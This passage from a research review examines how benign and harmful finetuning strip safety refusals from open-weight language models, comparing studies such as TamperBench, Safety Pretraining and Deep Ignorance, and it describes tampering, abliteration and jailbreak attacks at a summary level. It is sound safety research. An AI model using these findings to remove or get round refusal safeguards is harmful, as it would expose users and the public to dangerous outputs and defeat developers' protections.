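After finetuning on Dolly, the altered model had an ASR of 7%, compared with 52% for the unaltered one. The figures were 9% and 32% after Alpaca, and 9% and 63% after 100 harmful examples, so the benefit remained after both benign and harmful finetuning. Across two Llama and two Mistral models and three kinds of finetuning, the same change lowered the ASR in 11 of 12 tests, though sometimes only slightly, as with the Mistral models, which improved by 3 points after Alpaca.

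Before any finetuning, the change lowered the Llama model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and the altered model tended to refuse in fragments such as "No such thing." Milder versions of the change made the model more vulnerable to the obedience examples, with an ASR of up to 97.6%, compared with 84.3% without the change. When the researchers finetuned on mathematics with a higher learning rate, the change's advantage disappeared.

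They explain the benefit with a map of ASR around the model in weight space. The original model is in a narrow region of low ASR, while the altered model is in a wider one, so finetuning can move it further before it stops refusing. If that is right, a base model's distance from the edge of its low-ASR region could help predict its robustness after finetuning. However, one axis of the map is the average direction in which finetuning moved the models, which is known only after finetuning.

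### Safety data that resembles the finetuning data

Hsiung and colleagues also varied which safety examples the model saw. They ran the safety examples and the finetuning data through a chat model without safety training, recorded the final-layer activations at the last token, and ranked the safety examples by their average cosine similarity to the finetuning data. They trained versions of each base model on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, which were the most similar, the least similar, or a random selection. The finetuning data were the three sets in the table above and 100 Alpaca examples with answers in list form, which damage safety more than most harmless data does.

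In 35 of 36 comparisons, the variant was more harmful when its base model had learned from the most similar safety examples rather than the least similar. The exception was Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, finetuned on harmful data. The effect held across five base models, after both benign and harmful finetuning. The paper reports a largest difference of 10.33 points, but its tables contain five larger ones, up to 20 points for Gemma-2-2B finetuned on SAMSum. The median difference across all comparisons is 5 points.

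Finetuning did not cause all of this difference. Only some of the versions were equally safe at the start, although the paper describes them all that way. With 5,000 safety examples, the Gemma-2-2B versions were already 9 points apart before finetuning and averaged 7 points apart afterwards. The two Llama-2-7B versions started within half a point of each other and ended only 2 to 3 points apart on average. But with 1,000 examples, the gap between the Gemma-2-2B versions grew from 2 points to 13. Similarity probably matters, but how much varies a lot between models.

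The amount of safety data had a larger effect. For Llama-2-7B finetuned on Alpaca, using all 7,774 safety examples instead of a random 1,000 lowered the share of harmful responses from 56.3% to 32.3%. Choosing the least similar 1,000 instead of the most similar lowered it only from 48.3% to 45.3%.

Similarity can be measured before finetuning, unlike the ratio of retained safety, and computing it for a new dataset takes 5 to 10 minutes on one GPU. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering finetuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data of several chat models and pick the model whose safety data is least similar. They did not test this. Their experiments compare versions of the same base model, and a difference between Llama and Gemma could easily outweigh a 5-point effect. The researchers also advise developers to keep safety data private so that attackers can't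 imitate it, but then only the developers could make the forecast.

### Safety built into pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data rather than the safety training that follows it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the danger, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. They also turned these refusals into "moral education" essays on why such requests are wrong.

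They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures, gave them the same instruction and safety training, and finetuned them on GSM8K:

| Pretraining data | ASR after benign finetuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

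The paper's headline attack success rate is 8.4%. To reach it, the researchers also inserted a warning tag into harmful pretraining text and used a decoding method, SafeBeam, that discards continuations the model is likely to follow with the tag. Anyone who downloads the weights can bypass SafeBeam by using an ordinary decoding method.

The researchers also tested the models before instruction training by giving them the openings of harmful texts. The ordinary model completed 44% of them harmfully and the safety-pretrained model 11%. After safety training, both had an ASR near zero on harmful requests, but finetuning brought the difference back. Testing the pretrained-only models would therefore have ranked the variants correctly, while testing the finished chat models would have shown almost no difference between them.

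Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found a case where this early test fails. They inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, after every passage of up to 100 words in the pretraining data, and did the same in the later training on example conversations. The model learns to check its own output and stop when it becomes harmful. A second version added a hint about what the next passage would say. On harmful openings, the pretrained-only models had these ASRs:

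- ordinary pretraining: 9.89%
- pretraining with verdicts: 2.92%
- pretraining with verdicts and hints: 1.01%

After instruction and safety training, the ordinary model and the model with verdicts both refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Li and colleagues then finetuned them on GSM8K or harmful examples. The model with verdicts had an ASR of 0% after finetuning on GSM8K and 7% after finetuning on harmful examples. The ordinary model and the model released by Maini and colleagues both exceeded 75% after finetuning on harmful examples.

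These results depend on the model provider controlling the finetuning. The provider mixed 30 of each model's original training examples into the customer's data and, for the model with verdicts, also started every response with the marker that opens a verdict. Nobody can impose these measures on people who finetune downloaded weights. Without the two measures, the model with verdicts had an ASR of 20.75% after benign finetuning and 79.50% after harmful finetuning. The paper gives no figures for the ordinary model under these conditions, so it is unclear how much the verdicts help in an open-weight model.

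The version with hints had the lowest ASR of the three after pretraining, but after benign finetuning, apparently under the same conditions, its ASR was 33.50%, which is worse than the version without hints. The completion test may detect large differences, such as 44% against 11%, and still be useless for choosing between two models that both do well.

The benefit of changing the pretraining data has therefore outlasted benign finetuning, but there is no good evidence that it outlasts harmful finetuning in an open-weight setting. The finetuning tests on real text also used only models with 1.7 billion weights. Li and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 4 billion weights, but compared the sizes only on prompt-based attacks and on classifying harmful text.

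### A probe that favours the wrong model

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* comes from the same group as *Safety Pretraining* and includes a rare direct test of a probe as a predictor. The researchers used the same rewritten pages, refusals and tags, but introduced them at the start of a 600-billion-token pretraining run, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Before these were introduced, the models saw only safe text. The researchers gave all the models the same instruction and safety training, then finetuned them on GSM8K.

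They also trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text using the last layer's activations. The probes were most accurate in the models that had the safety material from the beginning of pretraining. With ordinary decoding, however, the model that first saw this material after 20% of pretraining was the safest after finetuning, so choosing the base model with the highest probe accuracy would not have produced the safest finetuned model.

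The mistake may have made little difference. One summary of the results describes both 0% and 20% as good starting points, so the two models may have performed similarly. The ranking could also be partly due to chance, since there were four starting points and apparently one pretraining run for each.

With SafeBeam, the model that had the safety material from the start was the safest after finetuning, so the probe would have identified the right model. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognise harmful text, which is roughly what the probe measures. With ordinary decoding, recognising harmful text is not enough to keep the model safe.

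The best starting point also depended on the attack. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how often GCG's search-tuned strings succeeded. With SafeBeam, the models that started after 20% or 60% resisted these strings much better than the model that started at 0%, even though the 0% model was the safest on plain requests after finetuning. Lost refusals and resistance to optimised jailbreaks may therefore need different predictors.

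### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering pretraining data can protect a model largely independently of refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times better than existing post-training defences. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

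The protection from filtering outlasted harmful finetuning on several models of one size, because finetuning had to teach the subject almost from nothing rather than uncover hidden knowledge. Filtering does not teach a model to refuse, so a variant might agree to every request about dangerous pathogens but give useless answers. A judge that looks only for compliance would count those answers as successful jailbreaks. The protection also covers only the filtered subject, not others such as phishing e-mails. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

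This explains why filtering can work well in one experiment and fail in another. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the safest pages, its ASR after finetuning was 5 points higher than that of a model trained on ordinary web data. They think the model had seen too little harmful content to learn how to respond to it. They tested whether the model complied with a broad range of harmful requests, most of which need no rare expertise.

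A filter must also remove the facts from which a model could work out the dangerous answer. Li and colleagues showed this with small models trained on invented drugs and effects. They deleted every statement that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it, but kept statements that started from a drug and named its effect. After benign finetuning, the model still correctly answered 43.2% of requests for a drug that would cause a particular harm. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect reduced that share to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

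A developer can check for this kind of protection before finetuning by testing the base model's knowledge. A low score is reassuring only if the knowledge is missing, because a little finetuning may restore knowledge that the model has only learned to suppress.

### Model size and the volume of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of safety training are fragile because it uses far less data than pretraining. The paper describes models as elastic, meaning that further finetuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Its theory treats a language model as a way of compressing data. The better the model fits a dataset, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Li and colleagues summarise the main result as saying that finetuning undermines what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to the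 dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data should deteriorate about 10,000 times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. This result is about compression in an idealised model and doesn't directly give a refusal rate.

To test the theory, Ji and colleagues trained models on desirable responses, such as safe answers, and then on undesirable ones. They compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and three checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Larger models and models with more pretraining lost the desirable behaviour faster at first, then declined more slowly. Models trained on more desirable examples started out better but could end up worse after training on enough undesirable ones.

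These experiments are closer to harmful finetuning than to benign finetuning, so they don't show that a larger model loses more refusals when someone finetunes it on mathematics. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example and might pick up any new behaviour faster, whether or not it resembles their pretraining. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare how quickly the same models learn a harmless new behaviour that is equally rare in the pretraining data.

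Hsiung and colleagues' models allow a rough check on the effect of size, because the larger and smaller versions were trained on the same safety examples and finetuning data. With all 7,774 safety examples, Llama-2-13B gave harmful responses more often than Llama-2-7B after finetuning on Alpaca (38.0% against 32.3%) and on SAMSum (53.3% against 29.7%). In the Gemma family, the larger model gave them less often, by a small margin after Alpaca and by 19 points after SAMSum. In both families, the model that gave fewer harmful responses before benign finetuning also gave fewer afterwards, so the base model's score was a better guide than its size, although it cannot rank models that score the same before that finetuning.

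## Controlled comparisons of finetuning methods and model families

If base models kept the same safety ranking under every kind of finetuning, a developer could finetune each candidate once, in whatever way was quickest, and pick the one whose variant refused the most harmful requests. Whether this works depends on what statisticians call an interaction. For base models A and B and finetuning methods 1 and 2,

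interaction = (ASR of A − ASR of B, under method 1) − (ASR of A − ASR of B, under method 2)

The ranking of base models by jailbreak robustness after finetuning holds across methods if the interaction between model and method is small compared with the gaps between the models. The larger the interaction, the less well results from one method predict results from another. Measuring this interaction requires finetuning several base models with several methods under the same conditions, which few studies have done.

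### When every model fails

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, presented at KDD) is the largest comparison, covering 21 open-weight models. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral models, half pretrained-only and half post-trained. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened against tampering. Each model went through nine kinds of tampering: benign full finetuning, benign LoRA, six kinds of harmful finetuning, and one attack that alters activations while the model runs.

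For each model and kind of tampering, an automatic search tried 40 configurations. The researchers kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, as long as the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. This limit excludes models that comply with everything but are too damaged to be very useful. Without it, the most harmful configuration of full finetuning cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. The limit is a little noisy because they used only 560 exam questions. A model that starts at 45% may lose 4.5 points, which is only about twice the standard error of its score.

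All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The six undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious tampering, and their worst cases were between 0.86 and 0.90.

The scores fall in such a narrow range that there is almost no variation to predict. Guessing 0.835 for all six models would give errors of no more than about 0.02. On the StrongREJECT scale, one extra point for how specific or convincing an answer is adds 0.125 to its score, so one extra point on about a quarter of the answers could account for the whole 0.03 gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models.

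Measurement noise makes this worse. Even a perfect predictor of the true scores can only reach a limited correlation with the measured ones:

highest expected correlation = √(true variance / (true variance + noise variance))

If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise was equally large, a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71, with the measured scores. With six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant, so even a perfect predictor would usually fall short of significance.

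Differences that existed before tampering mostly disappeared too. Mistral-7B-Instruct started with a score of 0.64 and its pretrained-only counterpart with 0.31, partly because the pretrained-only model often wrote nonsense. After tampering, their scores differed by at most 0.03.

Smaller models scored lower, but mainly because their answers were worse. The pretrained-only Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering and the 8B version 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). A predictor tested on models of very different sizes could therefore seem to work even if it only tracked capability. In two preliminary tests, larger models were no more robust. After harmful LoRA finetuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8B versions.

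These scores measure how harmful a model can become, not how easily it becomes harmful. Two models that both reach 0.84 may differ greatly in how many of the 40 configurations broke them. That count might be easier to predict than the maximum score, and it would matter to anyone worried about careless developers or unskilled attackers.

### Opposite patterns in Qwen3 and Llama 3

TamperBench includes seven Qwen3 and Llama 3 models in both pretrained-only and post-trained versions, so it can show whether post-training makes a model harder to corrupt. The answer depends on the family. These are average StrongREJECT scores after malicious tampering, according to a small judge model that the researchers ran alongside their main judge:

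| Model | Pretrained-only | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The small judge rated the post-trained model less harmful in all four Qwen3 pairs and more harmful in all three Llama pairs. Scores from the main judge, GPT-4o-mini, were higher but followed the same pattern, though the differences were very small for the two larger Llamas. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the small judge was trained to imitate the kind of StrongREJECT scores the main judge gives.

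The score's components explain much of the contrast. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for the pretrained-only version, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing. At 8B, the refusal rates were almost equal, and most of the difference came from answer quality. Both 8B Llamas refused 10% of requests, but the instruct model's answers were slightly better. Post-training had taught it to follow instructions well, and this skill survived tampering better than its refusals did. At 1B, the instruct Llama also refused less often than its pretrained-only counterpart (12% against 20%), so answer quality does not explain the whole contrast.

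Knowing only that a base model has had post-training is therefore not enough to predict whether its jailbreak robustness rose or fell. The seven pairs are also closer to two independent tests than to seven, because models in a family share much of their training.

One possible explanation is the method of safety training. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) measured how far refusal rates fell in 24 models after "abliteration", which removes the refusal direction from a model. They fell most in models trained with DPO, by a median of about 30 percentage points. In models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, they fell by only 5 to 8 points. Every Qwen3 model in the study had GRPO training, which fits their slightly better results in TamperBench. But because they all had it, the effect of GRPO is hard to separate from that of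 the rest of Qwen3's training. The drop varied widely among Gemma models with the same type of safety training, from about 48 points at 1B to 13 at 27B. A small drop can also mean that a model rarely refused in the first place.

### Hardened models

The hardened Llamas are a good test of whether a developer can build robustness into a base model, and most of them failed. CRL, which trains a model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless content apart, lowered the average score after benign finetuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It made no difference under malicious tampering, where the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

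TAR, which simulates tampering during training, did better. It lowered the worst case by 0.12, and the tampered model still refused 38% of harmful requests instead of 10%. But even before tampering, the hardened model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, but the score rose only to 24% when a judge model graded the answers by content.

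Hossain, Kowal and colleagues then applied seven hardening methods to three 8B models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Four of the methods changed the average malicious score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by no more than 0.04.

Differences between base models appeared when the researchers weakened one of the attacks. Against the weaker attack, adjusting the settings of a method called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the pretrained-only Llama-3-8B's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every hardened model they tested this way scored at least 0.82. A test that breaks every model may therefore hide real differences in the robustness of base models.

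### Three studies of Gemma

Results for Google's Gemma models show that a model family's reputation can be misleading. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied harmful finetuning to four chat models using six methods, then tested them on 1,900 unsafe questions, with three judge models voting on each answer. Before finetuning, Gemma-2-9B was robust and Mistral-7B was highly vulnerable. Gemma was also the hardest of the four to corrupt.

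Four of the methods were supervised, meaning the model learned to imitate example answers. LoRA and two related methods corrupted the other models but not Gemma 2. The other two methods, DPO and ORPO, were preference-based, and only ORPO corrupted Gemma 2. A developer who tested Gemma 2 only with LoRA would have concluded that it was safe from harmful finetuning.

Gemma 2 resisted both supervised training and DPO, but not ORPO. DPO uses only the comparison between preferred and rejected answers, while ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. To find out why the results differed, Zhang and colleagues examined which words the intermediate layers favoured. After LoRA, the later layers still favoured words of apology. After DPO they favoured hesitation, and after ORPO they favoured harmful content. This is a plausible explanation of why Gemma 2 needed both imitation and comparison,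 but the published illustration uses a single prompt.

After successful finetuning, the models largely lost their original strengths against particular categories of harm, and the categories in which they were most unsafe reflected the finetuning data. This agrees with TamperBench's finding that severe harmful finetuning removes most differences between base models, although Gemma 2 shows that this depends on the finetuning method working.

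In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Gemma, but they studied benign finetuning and an older model, Gemma-7B. To choose realistic methods, they collected almost 50,000 adapter configurations from Hugging Face, about 96% of which used LoRA. They then used several methods to finetune four chat models on ordinary conversations, and kept 235 variants that could still hold a sensible conversation. They used a guard model to evaluate these variants' answers to the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues.

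Before finetuning, 93.9% of Llama-3-8B's answers were safe, 92.1% of Gemma-7B's, 83.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 55.2% of Mistral-7B's. Finetuning lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Gemma was the only model with a significant average decline, and it became less safe in all eleven categories of harm. Llama hardly changed, although it had started less than two points above Gemma. Qwen improved slightly.

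The starting scores therefore predicted the large gap between Mistral and the rest but not the difference between Llama and Gemma. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemma, because technical problems prevented DPO training on it. In the other three models, DPO and supervised finetuning had similar typical effects on safety, but DPO's results were much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points rather than 9.9.

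The finetuning method mattered most for Mistral. LoRA often made it safer, as did IA3, which learns a few multipliers that rescale activations. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning, which learn artificial input vectors that accompany every prompt, often made it less safe. On average, P-tuning reduced safety in all eleven categories, with its largest drops in Mistral. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so theories about how finetuning changes the weights cannot explain this damage.

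A third Gemma appears in Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*. He finetuned three small chat models on medical, legal or financial data, using LoRA on a compressed copy of each model. These are the shares of 200 plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse, averaged over three seeds:

| Base model | Before finetuning | Medicine | Law | Finance |
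|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The models ranked in the same order in all three fields, so a base model's score predicted its rank after finetuning well, but it was less reliable for predicting how much robustness it lost. Gemma's rate rose eightfold after medical finetuning and hardly changed after legal finetuning.

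The ranking reversed when Paramkusham trained the models on the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public human preference dataset often used for safety training. Gemma's rate rose from 1.5% to 24.5%, while Llama's rose only from 8.5% to 10.5%. Most of the preferred answers are helpful replies rather than refusals, so they may have taught the most cautious model to comply more. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that further safety training by LoRA or ORPO made the larger Gemma 2 less safe, after harmful finetuning had failed to corrupt it.

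Gemma variants finetuned on financial data mixed with HH-RLHF answers had rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% across three seeds, so a ranking based on any one of these runs would be very unreliable.

Paramkusham also found that a scoring mistake had created a false interaction between finetuning data and base model. The first version of his paper reported that legal finetuning had severely weakened Llama's refusals, with a non-refusal rate of 70.2%. But the finetuned model had learned to write "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, which his keyword list didn't recognise. After he corrected the list, the rate was 10.2%. Gemma's results barely changed, so the mistake had made legal data look dangerous for Llama but harmless for Gemma.

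### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Most of the finetuning discussed so far teaches a model to imitate text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers to mathematics or programming problems, a program checks them, and training makes successful answers more likely. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, concluded that this method preserves safety. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 points after supervised training on worked reasoning.

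The average conceals a difference between base models. Combining the results for all 1,418 harmful prompts gives these rates:

| Base model | Training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
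| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most requests before reinforcement learning. All three runs that started from chat models made those models slightly more harmful, and the 4-point increase in the 32B model is more than three standard errors. Reinforcement learning still weakened safety far less than supervised training did. But other groups trained the two supervised models on different data, so the method may not account for the entire gap.

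*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the supervised results. In that paper, a smaller s1.1 model became much more compliant with harmful requests after harmless training on mathematical reasoning. Its written reasoning often included sentences justifying an answer to a harmful request, and at those sentences its activations showed less perceived harm and more compliance.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning should be safer. The training rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For any one prompt, the best compromise is

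new probability of response r ∝ old probability of r × exp(g(r) / β)

where g(r) is the chance that the response earns the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A harmful request has no correct answer for the program to reward, so g is 0 whether the model refuses or complies. A model that refused 90% of the time should go on refusing 90% of the time.

This treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning arithmetic can change how it responds to harmful requests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found this effect.

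They made two versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version saw ordinary web text, and the other saw harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. After identical instruction and safety training, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained both either with DPO on general preferences or with reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors:

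| Further training | Refusals lost, web text last | Refusals lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

The version that saw safety text last lost fewer refusals under both methods. The gap between the versions was 8.2 points under DPO and 10.8 under reinforcement learning, so the interaction was only 2.6 points. Both versions reached about 59% accuracy on the arithmetic, which rules out the possibility that one had simply changed less. Here, a property of the base model that was not visible in its refusal rate affected the loss of refusals under both methods, and a useful predictor would need to detect such a property.

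The safety text's effect may be hard to find in the models people use. The researchers inserted the same 500 million tokens after longer and longer pretraining, and the safety text's advantage under DPO shrank from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Most of the protection also disappeared when web text followed the safety text. The protected version refused more harmless requests too, and a classifier found little difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were, so the surviving effect was probably a general tendency to refuse.

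### How much there is to predict

The table lists these results alongside those of earlier experiments. The rows differ in their models and measures, so they show only roughly how the kinds of finetuning compare.

| Finetuning | Typical effect on safety | How far base models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Benign LoRA | Usually small. ASR rose by 1 to 10 points in the two safety-trained models that Paramkusham tested | Moderately. The order often holds, but the amount of damage varies |
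| Benign full finetuning | From almost none to a near-total loss of refusals, depending on how aggressive the training is | By 12 to 13 points between the released Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models after aggressive training |
| Preference-based, ordinary data | No consistent change in the chat models of Taraghi and colleagues, but a loss of 24 to 32 points in the small OLMo models | By 8 points between two models that refused equally often beforehand |
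| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 1 to 4 points more harmful answers in chat models, and 6 to 17 points fewer refusals in the small OLMo models | By 11 points between the same two OLMo models |
| Harmful | Most refusals disappear | Hardly at all at 7 to 8 billion weights (0.82 to 0.85 in TamperBench), although Gemma 2 resisted most methods |

With 100 training examples, LoRA had a small effect on responses to plain requests and did much less damage than full finetuning, but longer LoRA training could still do serious damage. Base-model jailbreaks also worked at least as often on LoRA variants as on fully finetuned ones.

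Base models differ most under benign finetuning, where a forecast would also help the most developers. TamperBench, the comparison with the most base models, concentrates on harmful finetuning, where there is little difference to predict. But it also tested its sixteen ordinary models under benign full finetuning and benign LoRA, and its code is public. Researchers could measure a property such as refusal strength in each of these models and test whether it correlates with the benign results. With sixteen models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.50 to be significant, and somewhat more in practice because the models come from only three families. Researchers would also need to repeat the benign runs with several seeds and fixed settings, because TamperBench reports the most harmful of 40 configurations, which an ordinary developer would not be searching for.

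## Surveys of existing models

Surveys test models already published or deployed, and they cover more kinds of finetuning than any laboratory comparison. But the models differ in many ways at once, and their developers often say little about training, so it is hard to tell why one is safer than another.

### A census of public finetunes

*Safety Direction Adapter* surveyed Hugging Face models with 1 to 2 billion weights in January 2026. It collected 2,688 variants of the four base models with the most finetunes. A keyword search of the model descriptions for finetuning and safety terms left 1,298. A language model then checked whether each description stated the task, the method, the training data and any safety measures. The paper chose by hand from the better-documented models and compared eight with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four with Qwen3-1.7B, which are both released chat models.

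Each model answered prompts from fifteen benchmarks, and three judge models, which often disagreed, voted on the answers. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better. The safety score rises as a model resists more harmful requests. The score for excessive refusal rises as it answers more harmless prompts, most of which sound harmful. The paper then reports

degradation = base model's score − variant's score

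A positive number means that the variant is worse than its base model or, for excessive refusal, that it refuses more harmless prompts. The average was −2.6 points for the Llama variants and +20.1 for the Qwen variants.

The researchers also tested four variants each of two larger models. The table gives the base model's score, the variants' average and the degradation:

| Base model | Safety | Harmless prompts answered |
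|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 55.8 → 50.9 (+4.9) | 27.4 → 30.0 (−2.6) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 → 64.7 (−0.7) | 46.4 → 26.3 (+20.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.6 → 66.0 (−1.4) | 35.1 → 31.3 (+3.8) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 → 52.7 (+2.3) | 44.6 → 41.1 (+3.5) |

Most of the difference between the small Llama and Qwen models comes from their starting refusal rates. The Llama chat model already refused almost three quarters of the harmless prompts, perhaps partly because every model in the study had a system prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe requests. It therefore had little room to become more cautious. The Qwen model had more room, and its variants ended up only 4 points below the Llama variants.

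Two models, one for code and one for assessing cyber threats, also lower the Llama average. They scored −12.6 and −10.3, while the other six averaged +0.4. All four Qwen variants refused more harmless prompts than their base model, by 9 to 30 points, but one is a guard model, which gives verdicts instead of ordinary answers. The difference between the two families disappeared in the larger models, so it is probably not a lasting one.

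### Comparing a variant with the wrong base model

One of the eight Llama "variants" is the pretrained-only Llama-3.2-1B, which the researchers included deliberately. Two others, a code model and Aegis-SFT-DPO, were probably finetuned from it rather than from the chat model. In one weight matrix halfway through the network, all three differ from the chat model by 18.3%, while the other five differ by 0.9% to 3.8%. The names of the two finetuned models also lack "Instruct" before the part that describes their finetuning.

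This changes what the safety results mean. Aegis-SFT-DPO, which was trained on a content-safety dataset, is 3.3 points safer than the pretrained-only model. The safety data looks seriously harmful only when the model is compared with the chat model, which scores 14.2 points higher. Without these two models and the pretrained-only one, the average loss of safety among the Llama variants falls from 4.9 points to 0.9. The maker of one of the remaining five deliberately removed its refusals, but it scored only 1.9 points below the chat model.

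The census also tested whether a change in the refusal direction indicates damage. Across the twelve small models, the direction's cosine similarity to the base model's had a rank correlation of only −0.23 with overall degradation, which includes general ability as well as safety. A Qwen variant for competitive programming kept almost the same refusal direction (cosine 0.97), but its safety score fell by 13.5 points.

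### Popular variants and matched pairs

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) tested two popular community variants of each of six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. It measured how often a classifier rated the output as hateful, not how often the models complied with harmful requests. A variant's label was a poor guide to how toxic its output was. An "uncensored" Llama-2-7B variant gave toxic output for 10% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the chat model, but a Gemma 2 variant with its refusals removed did so for only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the original.

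Hawkins and colleagues also finetuned the six chat models themselves, using LoRA on the Dolly dataset. The range of toxicity rates rose from 0.6–6.3% to 5.8–8.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat was the most toxic of the six before finetuning and the least toxic afterwards, so choosing the base model with the lowest toxicity rate would not have produced the least toxic variant.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in multi-turn conversations, made a smaller comparison between two published medical models and the Qwen3 models they were finetuned from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. The order of the two sizes held, but the larger model's lead shrank from 0.80 to 0.35. Two pairs from one developer show little about other base models.

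### Why public finetunes are not a random sample

A model family's average robustness depends on which variants researchers pick. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. A random sample of repositories could therefore include the same weights many times.

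The mix of families also changes over time. 10a Labs found that the share of new uncensored models built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Qwen's popularity. A survey that included uncensored models could make a family look fragile only because many people had chosen to remove its refusals.

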